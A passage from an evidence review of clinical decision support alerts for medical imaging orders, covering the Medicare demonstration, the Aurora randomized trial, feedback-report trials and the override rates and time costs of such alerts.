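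The other reason is that the share of unrated orders also changed. Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders, and the software rates 400 of them and finds 300 appropriate, or 75%. The clinicians then learn that choosing "other reason" avoids a bad rating, and they do this for 50 of the 100 orders that were not rated appropriate. The software now rates 350 orders and still finds 300 appropriate, so the score rises to 86% even though every patient gets the same scan as before.

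The next table shows how much this matters in the real data. The last column is the product of the other two and gives appropriate orders as a share of all orders, rated or not.

| Group | Orders the software could rate | Rated orders that were appropriate | All orders known to be appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% → 60% | 77% → 84% | 45% → 50% |
| B | 21% → 20% | 66% → 78% | 14% → 16% |
| C | 51% → 27% | 73% → 80% | 37% → 21% |
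| D | 17% → 19% | 71% → 79% | 12% → 15% |
| E | 52% → 70% | 62% → 75% | 32% → 52% |
| F | 45% → 41% | 82% → 80% | 37% → 33% |
| G | 42% → 36% | 78% → 84% | 33% → 30% |

Group G improved by six points on the usual measure, yet fewer of its orders were known to be appropriate. Group C's organization used the software less from the 17th month, and over 90% of the group's orders then went unrated. Group E's clinicians seem to have taken about a year to learn the form, after which the software could match many more of their orders to a criterion. The changes in groups C and E are little evidence of whether patients were getting the right scans.

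RAND's statistical models, which adjusted for the mix of specialties, also showed increases for four groups and decreases for three. According to the report to Congress, the higher scores would indicate success only if the rated share had stayed stable, and it did not.

That condition got lost when RAND published the results, covering 3,340 clinicians and 117,348 orders, in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2015. RAND's press release, *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction in Inappropriate* (2015), says that the increase in appropriate orders "indicates a successful intervention". But 2 Minute Medicine headlined its summary of the same paper *Appropriateness of imaging orders not improved by clinical decision support systems*. The data are not enough to tell which is right, because nobody knows how the unrated two-thirds of orders would have scored.

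### Whether doctors ordered fewer scans

Medicare's bills avoid this problem because they include every scan, whether or not the software could rate the order. Timbie and colleagues used the bills to count scans per patient from January 2009 to November 2013 for 5,744 clinicians in the participating practices and 41,538 in similar counties elsewhere.

The participants already ordered more scans than the comparison clinicians before the demonstration, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured how much each group's scanning changed and subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. They also gave more weight to the comparison clinicians who most resembled the participants, for example in specialty and how sick their patients were.

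Scanning fell among both participants and comparison clinicians. In group F, the general decline was 3.3 scans per 100 patients, which a hospital with no comparison group could easily have credited to its new software. RAND estimated the software's own contribution in that group at 1.1 scans per 100 patients, with a margin of error that included zero.

The software had a statistically significant effect in only two groups. Scans fell by an extra 1.1 per 100 patients in group C and 1.3 in group G. When the researchers compared the feedback phase with the silent phase instead of the years before the demonstration, only group G showed a reduction. Both results also depended on how the researchers handled months in which a clinician had scans on record but no patient visits, so RAND considered them weaker than their margins of error suggest. The group C result is also odd because that group had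 mostly stopped using the software by early 2013.

The comparison with earlier years includes the effect of the whole program, including the extra work of filling in the form. Clinicians in Timbie and colleagues' focus groups said ordering a scan took nearly twice as long as before. If extra effort alone discouraged scanning, as Sistrom and colleagues suggested for ultrasound at Massachusetts General, scanning should have fallen, but five of the seven groups showed no clear reduction.

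The evidence against an effect is stronger in some groups than in others. In group D, plausible results ranged from 0.6 fewer scans per 100 patients to 0.5 more, so a large effect is unlikely. In group F, they ranged from 2.7 fewer to 0.5 more, so a moderate effect is possible. The practices had also volunteered, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure.

RAND also looked for signs of learning in individual clinicians. Among the 281 who ordered most often, it checked whether those with many inappropriate orders in the first 90 days of feedback cut back in the next 90. One of 12 versions of this test showed a statistically significant link, about what chance would produce. Most of these clinicians had no inappropriate orders in the first period, so the test had limited statistical power.

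### What RAND recommended

RAND advised against extending the system to more Medicare patients until its problems were fixed. By the time the report came out in November 2014, Congress had passed a law making such software mandatory.

Much of RAND's advice concerned the criteria. It wanted them to cover more situations, state how strong the evidence was, and include alternatives other than scans, which would have helped with the many inappropriate orders for which the software offered no alternative. It also recommended that the specialists who perform a procedure not be the only ones writing its guidelines. Leaders of the participating organizations had complained that specialty societies have an interest in recommending imaging, especially when the evidence is weak. One organization estimated that 20% to 30% of the criteria conflicted with its own standards of care.

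RAND also wanted the advice to come earlier, while the doctor was still deciding, and the software to draw on the patient's record so that nobody had to type information twice. It suggested starting with only those guidelines that had good evidence and wide agreement behind them, much like the Brigham's lung-clot tool and Virginia Mason's rules.

Congress had also asked whether doctors who order well should be exempt from the checks. RAND used a decision model to weigh two mistakes, exempting a doctor who orders badly and burdening one who orders well. Suppose the first mistake is twice as bad as the second, and a good doctor is one whose orders are appropriate at least 75% of the time. If *p* is the probability that a doctor is good, the expected loss is 2(1 − *p*) from exempting the doctor and *p* from not doing so. Exemption is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above two-thirds.

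A good record also goes out of date. In RAND's example, there is a 5% chance each month that the doctor's rate changes to a new value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The new value has a one-in-four chance of meeting the target. If the probability that the doctor meets the target is *p* today, it is 0.25 + (*p* − 0.25) × 0.95^*k* after *k* months. Even for a doctor who certainly meets the target today, this probability stays above two-thirds for only 11 months, so that is the longest possible exemption.

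RAND pointed out a loophole in the model. A doctor could protect a good record by making sure that doubtful orders went unrated. RAND proposed that doctors should qualify for an exemption only if the software could rate a minimum share of their orders. It also said there was little point in exempting anyone from software that had not yet proved useful.

### How much better coverage would have helped

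RAND's main explanation for the weak results is that most orders received no advice. Timbie and colleagues compare this to diluting the dose of a drug. They think it "possible (or even likely)" that scanning would fall if the software were easier to use and clinicians were more engaged. Peter Hussey, the lead author of the *JAMA* paper, told RAND that he expected improved tools to reduce scanning more.

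Better coverage would have led to more changed orders, but probably not enough to reduce scanning much. Suppose the software had rated all 1,000 orders in the earlier table, and clinicians had responded as they did to the orders it could rate. It would have found 72 inappropriate orders instead of 25, and clinicians would have changed or cancelled about five of them instead of two. Only about two of those five would have been cancellations. Including the few uncertain orders that clinicians would also have cancelled, scanning would have fallen by about 0.3%.

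The differences between groups also give no sign that coverage was the main obstacle, though seven groups are too few to prove much. The software rated 60% of orders in group A and 70% in group E, the highest coverage in the demonstration, but RAND found no reduction in scanning in either group. The two groups with a significant reduction had coverage of 27% and 36%.

This calculation could be too pessimistic, because it assumes that clinicians would respond to each alert as they did before. Someone who has seen "not covered by guidelines" on two orders out of three may stop reading the messages. Software that could rate nearly every order might get more attention. The unrated orders may also have included more doubtful scans than the rated ones, particularly if some clinicians were deliberately avoiding ratings. But many were probably scans to monitor a known cancer, which are often justified.

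If clinicians had cancelled every order rated inappropriate, scanning would have fallen by 2.5% at the demonstration's actual coverage and by about 7% at full coverage. That reduction would be worthwhile only if the ratings identify scans that patients can do without, which the demonstration could not test because it did not collect scan results. The review by Timbie and colleagues describes one earlier study that did, at the HealthPartners medical group in Minnesota. Scans that the software rated appropriate were no more likely to show an abnormality than the others.

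## Randomized trials

RAND blamed the demonstration's weak results mainly on the two-thirds of orders that received no advice. The Aurora Health Care trial, which ran from December 2016 to December 2017, helps check that explanation. It randomly assigned clinicians to see alerts or not, so the two groups were alike at the start, unlike those in the demonstration or the hospital studies. Aurora did not let clinicians type in their own reason for a scan, and its software left less than a quarter of high-cost scans unscored. Even so, the alerts cut targeted scans by only 6%, and Doyle and colleagues detected no change in the total number of high-cost scans.

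### How Aurora ran the trial

Aurora is the largest health system in Wisconsin, with 15 hospitals and more than 150 clinics. It told 3,524 doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, podiatrists and midwives about the study by email and gave them three weeks to opt out, which 13 did. A computer then assigned 1,755 of the rest to see alerts and 1,756 to order scans as before.

The software scored orders without showing alerts for eight months before the trial, and continued to do so for the control group during the trial year. The researchers could therefore count targeted scans, the orders that met the rule for an alert, in both groups. They had chosen that count as their main outcome before the trial began.

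Aurora usually showed an alert only when an order scored below 7 and an alternative scored higher. For the first four months, it also showed alerts for orders scoring 7 or 8 when an alternative scored higher, and for orders scoring below 7 when none did. The trial's public registration, *Clinical Decision Support (CDS) for Radiology Imaging* (Abraham 2016), defined the main outcome by a similarly wide rule, but the published paper uses the narrower one. Doyle and colleagues say the results are similar either way, which is reassuring because the main result only narrowly reached statistical significance.

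In the trial, 97% of alerts listed at least one alternative, and every alternative scored above 4 and no lower than the original order.

### What the alerts changed

The table gives the number of scans each clinician ordered over the year. The changes are adjusted for how much each clinician ordered before the trial. The last column gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Scans per clinician | Control group | Change with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
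|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted scans | 17.0 | −1.12 | −2.11 to −0.13 |
| Targeted CTs | 10.5 | −0.94 | −1.63 to −0.25 |
| Targeted MRIs | 5.1 | −0.11 | −0.60 to 0.39 |
| Targeted scans scored 1–3 (red) | 5.9 | −0.40 | −0.89 to 0.09 |
| Targeted scans scored 4–6 (yellow) | 11.1 | −0.76 | −1.48 to −0.04 |
| All high-cost scans | 108.3 | −1.74 | −5.90 to 2.42 |
| All low-cost scans | 370.1 | −9.38 | −21.76 to 3.01 |

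The 1,755 clinicians who saw alerts ordered an average of 1.12 fewer targeted scans each, or about 2,000 fewer in the year, though anything from 230 to 3,700 is plausible. They still ordered about 27,000 targeted scans.

CT accounted for four-fifths of the reduction. Targeted CTs fell by 9%, while targeted MRIs hardly changed. Doyle and colleagues had not planned to split the result this way, and the confidence intervals for the two percentage changes overlap, so the difference between CT and MRI could be chance.

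At Aurora, red and yellow orders both fell by about 7%, so red alerts were apparently no more persuasive than yellow ones. Clinicians in the Medicare demonstration were likewise no more willing to give up inappropriate orders than uncertain ones.

The trial rules out effects at Aurora as large as those the hospital studies reported. According to Abraham, those studies had found declines of 20% to 70% in the rate of inappropriate scanning and 20% to 30% in high-cost scans. Based on these results, the researchers designed the trial to reliably detect a 13% fall in targeted scans. The final data are consistent with a fall of at most about 12% in targeted scans and 5% in all high-cost scans. The true effect may well be below 6%, because when a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too high.

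### Why the total did not move

Targeted scans made up less than one in five of the high-cost scans that Aurora's clinicians ordered, according to J-PAL's *Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Imaging in the United States*, a summary by the MIT-based research network that helped run the trial. In the control group, they made up 17 of 108. If no other scans had replaced the targeted scans that the alerts prevented, the total would have fallen by about 1%. The trial could not have detected a drop that small because its margin of error on the total was about 4% either way.

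Many of those scans were probably replaced by other scans. For the average clinician, 69% of alerts offered at least one other high-cost scan as an alternative. A doctor who replaced a CT with a better-scoring MRI followed the software's advice without reducing the total number of high-cost scans. Doyle and colleagues could not count these swaps because clinicians rarely changed an order inside the alert window, and the data did not make it easy to connect a cancelled order with the new one that replaced it. The estimated fall in all high-cost scans, 1.74, is larger than the fall in targeted ones, so the trial doesn't show that swapping was common.

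The software also left some orders unrated, so they could never cause an alert, but rating them would not have helped much. If a quarter of high-cost scans had no score, and scoring them would have led clinicians to drop targeted scans at the same rate as before, each clinician would have ordered about 1.5 fewer targeted scans a year instead of 1.1, out of 108 high-cost scans. Low coverage did weaken the demonstration, as RAND said, but Aurora had more than twice the coverage and its clinicians still kept the great majority of the orders the software advised against.

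### Who responded, and for how long

A few clinicians ordered most of the targeted scans. Doyle and colleagues sorted clinicians into four equal groups by how many targeted scans each had ordered before the trial.

| Group, by earlier targeted scans | Targeted scans per control clinician | Change with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 0.7 | −0.25 (36%) |
| Second | 3.8 | −0.59 (16%) |
| Third | 10.4 | −0.45 (4%) |
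| Most | 53.7 | −3.56 (7%) |

The alerts reduced targeted scans by the largest percentage among clinicians who ordered almost none, but that amounted to a quarter of a scan per clinician per year. The heaviest orderers accounted for nearly four-fifths of all targeted scans and about three-quarters of the reduction. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Targeted scans fell by 9% in outpatient clinics and 7% in emergency departments and did not fall among hospital inpatients, but chance could explain those differences too.

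The effect lasted the year, with the alerts reducing targeted scans by 0.18, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.25 per clinician in successive quarters, from a base of a little over four. In the MIT Sloan press release *Clinical Decision Support software may hold the key to guiding providers* (2019), Doyle says the team had worried about alert fatigue, in which people who see many alerts stop paying attention to them. The trial found no sign of it, but it would have been hard to detect, because the data for the last quarter were consistent with anything from a reduction of 0.57 scans to a slight increase.

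Aurora's alerts were also rare. Under the narrower rule, the average clinician would have seen about 15 a year, and the heaviest orderers saw about one a week. Persistence at that rate is weak evidence about software that interrupts its users several times a day.

### What random assignment removes

Without a control group, Aurora would have reported a 10% decline in targeted scans ordered by clinicians in the alert group, from a rate of 17.0 a year in the eight months before the trial to 15.3 during it. But the control group's rate also fell by about 4%, from 17.7 to 17.0, though its members never saw an alert. The cause may have been the season, the national trend or chance. Whatever it was, it would have affected both groups, so comparing the groups removes its effect.

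The comparison also removes the problem of motivated hospitals, because Aurora's two groups had the same leaders and the same contracts with insurers.

Control clinicians could still have picked up the advice from colleagues who saw the alerts, which would make the trial understate the effect. Doyle and colleagues think this was a minor problem, because the reduction was about as large in emergency departments, where clinicians more often decide in teams, as in outpatient clinics. They also found no evidence that clinicians changed the reasons they entered or that they passed orders to colleagues without alerts, though they describe their check on the reasons as limited.

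A trial in a single health system cannot show whether its result would hold elsewhere. A hospital with more wasteful ordering might see a larger fall, and one whose doctors resented the software might see none. The German MIDAS trial addresses this problem by including four university hospitals. To address influence between colleagues, it randomizes whole departments to use the European version of the American criteria or to go without. Its researchers describe the obstacles they met in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* and report the numerical results separately.

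The Aurora trial also measured scan orders rather than patient outcomes. Nobody knows whether the 2,000 missing scans would have found anything, whether patients who went without them did worse, or how much later care those patients avoided. The software's designers intended it to improve the choice of scan, but the trial measured that only with the software's own scores.

### Alerts in smaller trials

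The smaller trials of alerts are no more encouraging. Researchers at the Brigham tested an alert for ankle and foot X-rays at an urgent care center. The alert was based on the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a well-validated checklist for deciding which injuries need an X-ray. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* (Tajmir, Raja and colleagues, 2017) reports that care followed the rules for ankle X-rays in 93% of visits to clinicians with the alert and 62% of visits to clinicians without it. But the clinicians with the alert ordered ankle X-rays more often, in 64% of visits compared with 49%.

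The likely reason is that their patients had worse injuries. Fractures were found in 19% of visits in the alert group and 9% in the control group. Only 26 of the 66 randomized clinicians saw a patient with a suitable ankle injury, 10 in the alert group and 16 in the control group. Six of the 10 were physician assistants, compared with four of the 16. With so few clinicians, chance can easily produce two groups that see different patients, so the trial cannot show whether the alert prevented any X-rays. Adherence was also better partly because the alert made clinicians enter the facts on which the rules depend, which the control group's notes often left out.

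In a larger trial, *Behavioural nudges to reduce low-value care for low back pain* (published in April 2026), Altinger, Sharma and colleagues randomized eight emergency departments in Sydney to receive alerts for clinicians, posters for patients in the waiting room, both, or neither. The alerts appeared when a clinician ordered imaging or an opioid for back pain, and suggested alternatives. Low-value care meant an unjustified scan or X-ray of the lower back, an opioid prescription at discharge, or both.

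Low-value care occurred in 39.4% of visits in departments with alerts and 35.0% in those without. After adjustment, the odds were 1.31 times as high with alerts (confidence interval 0.84 to 2.05). The interval is wide, ranging from a modest benefit to a doubling of the odds, because randomizing eight departments gives far less information than randomizing 3,770 patients would. The outcome also combines imaging with opioids, which could mask an effect on either one. The posters did not significantly reduce low-value care either, although they may have weakened patients' belief in the value of imaging, according to the abstract of *Behavioural nudges to reduce low-value care for low back pain* (2026).

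An experiment with invented patients found a larger but short-lived response. *Effect of clinical decision rules, patient cost and malpractice information* (Gimbel, Pirrallo and colleagues, 2018) reports how 167 emergency clinicians responded to the case of a 58-year-old woman who had slipped on ice and hit her head. She did not need a scan under the Canadian CT Head Rule, a validated guide to which minor head injuries need one. At first 116 clinicians ordered a CT, and after they read the rule, 76 did. The researchers then showed them what the scan would cost the patient, and court cases against doctors who had not scanned. Neither changed the number of orders much.

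The second woman, aged 62, had also fallen and also did not need a scan. For her, 109 clinicians ordered a CT, almost as many as at the start. Gimbel and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it. Clinicians may have followed the rule for the first patient because the screen clearly showed that it applied. If advice works only while people are looking at it, an alert would have to appear on every order to have an effect, and clinicians would learn little from it.

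All 167 clinicians in this experiment saw the rule. The researchers randomized only whether the cost or the court cases came first. The drop from 116 to 76 is therefore a before-and-after result, measured minutes apart on people who knew they were in a study. Doyle and colleagues nonetheless describe the experiment as having randomized access to the rule and take it as a sign that decision support could have large effects.

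### Reports that compare doctors with their colleagues

Trials of feedback, in which doctors get regular reports on their past orders like those the Brigham sent, have done somewhat better.

Raja, Ip and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Performance Feedback Reports on Adherence to Evidence-Based Guidelines*, tested feedback reports for physicians ordering CT scans for lung clots. All 43 senior physicians in one emergency department already had the alerts. The trial randomly assigned 22 of them to receive a quarterly email as well. The email showed the physician's adherence to the guideline, number of scans per 1,000 patients and yield (the share of scans that found a clot), next to the other physicians' anonymous figures. It also listed the patients whose scans had not followed the guideline.

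Adherence rose from 78.3% to 85.2% among the physicians who got the emails and stayed at about 78% among the others. In the email group, scans fell from 20.2 to 18.1 per 1,000 patients and yield, the share of scans that found a clot, rose from 11.2% to 13.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. These physicians found 61 clots in 544 scans the year before the emails and 62 clots in 474 scans afterwards. This pattern would be expected if only unnecessary scans had been removed, but the numbers are too small to show that this happened.

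Raja gave this explanation in AuntMinnie's *Feedback helps docs adhere to CT imaging guidelines* (2015): "I want them to know that we're watching." He also thought doctors are competitive and don't like to differ from their colleagues. When only the ordering doctor sees an alert, the doctor has neither of these reasons to follow it.

Zafar and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Clinical Decision Support-Generated Report Cards Versus Real-Time Alerts*, randomized eight primary care practices to receive either report cards or live alerts about MRI for lower-back pain. All eight later received both. Compared with the period before any feedback, doctors were 38% less likely to order an MRI on the day of the visit when they received only report cards and 27% less likely when they received both. Alerts alone made no difference.

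The 38% figure is uncertain because it compares practices with their own past, so part of it may come from a trend, and because only 54 of the 108 doctors stayed for all three periods. Randomization makes the comparison between report cards and alerts, which ran at the same time, more reliable, but the trial had only eight practices. The doctors got their cards every four to six months, according to *What behaviour change techniques have been used to improve adherence*, a review of efforts to improve back imaging. Two or three reports a year are a much smaller burden than an alert on every order.

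Pooled results are more modest. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* (Badejo, Saleeb and colleagues, 2024) combined the randomized trials of feedback on imaging and found that feedback reduced orders by 1.5 per 1,000 patients (interval 0.4 to 2.6), a fall of roughly 5% from the usual rate of about 31. The effect on whether orders were appropriate was unclear. Two trials that added feedback to another measure, one of them on lung-clot CT, found a seven-point gain in appropriate orders, but they covered only 107 clinicians in total. Badejo and colleagues had planned to include observational studies in the main analysis but left them out, partly because their results differed from those of the trials. Observational and trial results also differ for alerts.

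The 5% fall from feedback applies to every imaging order in the trials, while the 6% fall from Aurora's alerts applies to one high-cost scan in six, so the two are not the same achievement. However, the feedback trials included X-rays and ultrasound, which doctors may be more willing to give up than a CT.

The newest feedback trial concerns CT scans of the neck. It divided 78 emergency doctors at five hospitals into three groups, which received digital feedback on their scans, both digital and in-person feedback, or no feedback (UCSF CODEX, *Editor's Pick*). Chamberlin, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) found reductions of 1.26 scans per doctor per month with digital feedback and 1.43 with both kinds in *Randomised controlled trial of audit-and-feedback strategies to reduce imaging overutilisation*. Both results barely reached statistical significance, and there is no clear sign that adding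 in-person feedback was worth the effort.

Teaching clinicians to order less imaging has had mixed results. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging*, a review, describes a randomized trial in which meetings and materials about the ankle rules cut emergency physicians' use of ankle X-rays from 98% of patients to 76%, while a control group stayed at 99%. In a trial reported in *Standardized Patient Communication and Low-Value Spinal Imaging*, people playing patients coached primary care clinicians during three 20-minute visits, but the clinicians' use of low-value spinal imaging did not change significantly. The ankle trial had more room for improvement, since nearly every patient was getting an X-ray.

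### The default that nobody has tested

A trial at Mount Sinai in New York would have filled the largest gap in this evidence. Its registered plan, *Clinical Decision Support (CDS) for Outpatient Radiology Imaging* (Mendelson 2015), was to randomize 2,038 outpatient clinicians and use the same scoring software as Aurora. Alerts would appear for a CT or MRI with a red score, or with a yellow score if a green alternative existed. The main difference from Aurora was that each alert would include an already ticked box to remove the scan from the clinician's unsigned orders, so clinicians would have to untick it to keep the scan.

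A hurried clinician who ignored the alert got the scan at Aurora but would have lost it at Mount Sinai. The alert would still have been a soft stop there, because keeping the order took one click.

The trial produced no result because a software setup error sent the alerts to everyone, including the intended control group. The researchers ended the work in May 2016, according to J-PAL's *Clinical Decision Support for Outpatient High-Cost Radiology Ordering in the United States*, and the registration lists the trial as withdrawn.

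Doyle and colleagues mention the default as one of several things a hospital could change, along with how often alerts appear and whether they show a scan's cost or radiation dose. A default could also replace the order with the highest-scoring alternative. None of the trials compared any of these settings with another. Aurora narrowed its rule after four months, but for everyone in the alert group at once, so we can't tell from the change which rule works better.

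The effect of suggesting an alternative to the ordered scan is also untested. In the Medicare demonstration, clinicians changed more orders when the software suggested another scan, but the suggestions weren't assigned at random, and orders that have a good substitute may be easier to change. No trial here tested an alert that recommends no scan and offers other care instead, such as the prompt physical therapy appointment that Virginia Mason gave patients with back pain. The trials also did not test hard stops, calls to a radiologist or a required reason for an override. The evidence for all of these comes from nonrandomized hospital studies.

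Such comparisons would need very large trials. With 3,511 clinicians, Aurora could reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 targeted scans a year, somewhat more than the alerts' total effect. To reliably detect a difference between two alert designs that was half as large as Aurora's effect, a trial would need about 22,000 clinicians. A change of default is better suited to a trial of ordinary size because it affects even the clinicians who never read the alert.

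## Order logs and interviews: overrides, time costs and alert fatigue

Clinicians who saw alerts in the Aurora trial ordered only about 6% fewer targeted scans than colleagues who saw none. The trial counted scans, so its results don't show what clinicians did with each alert or why they kept most of their orders. Hospital ordering systems log whether an alert appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and whether the clinician then changed the order, but researchers have had to ask clinicians for their reasons.

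### What counts as an override

An override is a decision to keep the original order despite an alert against it. Published override rates for imaging alerts range from about 20% to 99%, mostly because researchers count overrides differently.

The highest override rate comes from the University of Washington. *The Costs and Benefits of Clinical Decision Support* (Fischer Lees, White and colleagues, 2025) examined scan alerts at one academic medical center from July 2021 to June 2022 and found that clinicians changed the order after 1% of them. The lowest rate comes from *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department* (Zihao Yan and colleagues at the Brigham, 2017), which reported that clinicians went against the software's advice in nearly 20% of 2,993 scans for lung clots. For the same scan in hospital inpatients, *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support System on Computed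 Tomographic Pulmonary Angiogram* (Amita Sharma and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, 2024) found a rate of 44%, or 1,064 of 2,429.

| Setting | Overrides as a share of | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, scan alerts | alerts shown | 99% |
| Brigham, alerts about repeat CTs | alerts shown | 95% |
| Medicare demonstration | orders rated inappropriate | 93% |
| Mass General Brigham, inpatient lung-clot CTs | scans done | 44% |
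| Emergency lung-clot CTs (Yan) | scans done | nearly 20% |

The lung-clot studies report overrides as a share of all scans done, including those the software recommended. That total excludes orders that clinicians cancelled on the software's advice, because those produced no scan. A 20% override rate therefore does not mean that clinicians followed 80% of alerts.

That reading would be misleading for the inpatient study, in which Sharma and colleagues could identify only four cancelled scans, according to Radiology Business. If those were the only orders the advice stopped, clinicians overrode it more than 99% of the time, as they did in Washington. Yet use of the scan fell by 7.4%, from 17.5 to 16.2 per 1,000 admissions. At the old rate, the hospitals would have done about 195 more scans that year, so the logged cancellations explain almost none of the drop. Either doctors decided against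 the scan before starting an order, or something else reduced scanning, such as the dye shortage that had prompted the tool.

The rate also depends on what the software counts as an alert. In the Medicare demonstration group whose doctors ignored 99% of alerts, nearly all the alerts required no action. Counting only orders rated inappropriate, as in the table, is fairer to the clinicians, but the rate is still 93%.

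Even the rule behind the advice can be ambiguous. Most lung-clot alerts use the Wells score, which adds up points for a patient's signs and history, to a maximum of 12.5. In the version these alerts use, a patient needs more than four points to go straight to a CT, and three points depend on the doctor's opinion that a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis.

*Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* (Medson, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the measured override rate depends on the Wells score's three-point judgement item. The study worked out scores afterwards from the records of 1,566 patients at a Swedish teaching hospital whose ordering system had no Wells alert. When every patient got the three points, 26% of the scans had gone against the rule. When only patients whose record listed a clot as a possible diagnosis or mentioned a decision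 rule got them, 53% of the same scans had. A smaller American audit, reported in AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?*, found that 25% or 37.3% of scans went against the Wells score, depending on how it was applied. Only 21.7% failed all the guidelines the audit checked.

Override rates also depend on how much effort an override takes. Clinicians in Yan's study could dismiss the alert without giving a reason. Those in the Medicare demonstration had to sign a statement that the order was what they wanted, which seems to have stopped few of them. At the Brigham, having to justify a repeat CT led doctors to cancel about 1 in 13. One system's override rate is therefore a poor guide to another's unless both require the same effort to override.

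### Whether the overridden scans were mistakes

Yan and colleagues checked the results of scans ordered against the software's advice. They studied every patient who had a CT for a suspected lung clot between January 2011 and August 2013 in an emergency department with about 60,000 visits a year. The software recommended the CT for patients with a Wells score above 4 and a D-dimer blood test for the rest. Most overrides consisted of skipping the blood test.

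Scans showed a clot 4.2% of the time when clinicians overrode the advice (about 25 of 590 scans) and 11.2% of the time when they did not (about 270 of 2,400), according to HealthDay's *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017). Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding* reports that, after adjustment for patients' risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were still 51% lower with an override. Yan and colleagues concluded that purely informational alerts are unlikely to be enough if doctors can ignore them.

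Overridden scans do find clots less often than scans that followed the advice, but they would even if every override had been sensible. The scans that followed the advice include all the patients with high Wells scores and the low-score patients with a raised D-dimer blood test. The overridden scans are nearly all of low-score patients who had no D-dimer test. If the score and the test predict clots at all, the overridden scans must find them less often. Statistical adjustment for risk factors cannot make up for the missing test results.

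The software had told these doctors to do a blood test before scanning, not to send the patient home. Suppose the test would have been normal in 40% of the 590 patients. Skipping it then led to 236 unnecessary scans, but it saved the other 354 patients, who would have been scanned anyway, from waiting for the result. Nearly all 25 clots would have been among those 354. If the test would have been normal in only 10%, skipping it looks much more reasonable. We can't tell from yields alone which case is closer to the truth.

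Judging the overrides also means deciding how many negative scans are worth doing to find one clot. Richardson (2021), in *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, quotes an emergency clinician describing colleagues who would "rather order 10 extra CTs than miss 1 PE" (pulmonary embolism, or lung clot). Taken literally, this implies a minimum yield of one clot in 11 scans, or 9%. The overridden scans in Yan's study fall short of that standard, with 23 negative scans for each clot found, while the overridden inpatient scans easily meet it, with six.

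Inpatient scans that went against the advice found clots more often than emergency scans that followed it. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, yield was 14.2% after an override and 18.3% when doctors followed the recommendation. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* describes this as a 29% relative increase, but it compares two groups of patients in the same year, not yield before and after the tool arrived. The four-point gap is small for a score meant to separate likely clots from unlikely ones, which suggests that it sorts inpatients less well than emergency patients. Sharma and colleagues think many clinicians skip the D-dimer in hospital because they believe it flags too many patients who have no clot.

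Doctors also know things about a patient that the form leaves out. Timbie and colleagues describe a specialist in the Medicare demonstration who wanted to check an elderly patient with heart disease for a brain aneurysm, though the doctor thought one unlikely. The software recommended a CT angiogram. The doctor agreed that this was the best test in general but feared that it would strain the patient's heart, so the doctor kept the original order, which was logged as an ignored alert.

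In 257 of the Swedish patients, the CT showed a condition other than a clot, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung, that could at least partly explain the symptoms. Medson and colleagues doubt that many of these conditions needed a CT to diagnose. They are equally cautious about the clots, because 55 of the 265 were in the smallest branches of the lung arteries, where doctors disagree about whether to treat, and the blood thinners used for treatment carry a 7% risk of major bleeding. A positive scan is therefore weak evidence that the override was right.

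The clearest mistakes are scans of patients whose D-dimer blood test was already normal. None of 60 such scans in the inpatient study found a clot. With so few scans, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, but the Swedish figures are similar. There, 3 of 94 such patients had a clot, all in the smallest branches. Doctors ordered 55 of the 94 scans after the result was available, on average three and a half hours later. These scans were only 6% of the Swedish total, so stopping them all would have reduced the scanner's workload only modestly.

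### The price of one changed order

At the University of Washington, alerts took a median of 12 seconds to load, and clinicians closed them a median of 2 seconds later. Fischer Lees and colleagues calculated that the alerts took up 38 minutes of clinicians' time for each order they changed.

The two medians alone give less than 38 minutes. At 14 seconds per alert and one changed order per 100 alerts, clinicians spend 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes, on alerts for each changed order. Rounding could explain the difference. One changed order per 163 alerts is a rate of 0.61%, which rounds to 1%, and 163 alerts at 14 seconds each take 38 minutes. A few very slow alerts could also explain it, because they raise the average time without moving the median. At a rate of exactly 1%, an average of 23 seconds per alert gives 38 minutes.

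Either way, the result was far worse than the researchers had expected. They had assumed, based on the medical literature and expert opinion, that good software would change 8% of the orders it questioned, which at the same speed would take about three minutes per changed order. The hospital was using one of the three leading products, so a poor choice of vendor probably doesn't explain the result.

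Without the 12 seconds of loading, the time spent per changed order would have fallen to about five minutes. But faster software would not have raised the 1% figure, because closing the window after two seconds leaves hardly any time to consider a list of alternative scans.

The 38-minute figure may understate the time clinicians spent per scan avoided, because a changed order often replaces one scan with another. Only 37% of the inappropriate orders that clinicians changed or cancelled in the Medicare demonstration were cancelled. If the same share applied in Washington, clinicians spent more than an hour and a half for each scan that the alerts eliminated.

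Order logs can understate the software's effect because they record only what happens while an alert is open. They miss cases where a doctor dismisses an alert but cancels the order an hour later, or skips the same scan for the next patient. At Aurora, clinicians rarely changed an order inside the alert window, yet the alerts prevented about one targeted scan for every 13 shown, or roughly 7%. If each alert took 14 seconds, that is about three minutes of clinicians' time per avoided scan. The contrast with Washington partly reflects the method of counting and probably also Aurora's more selective rule for showing alerts.

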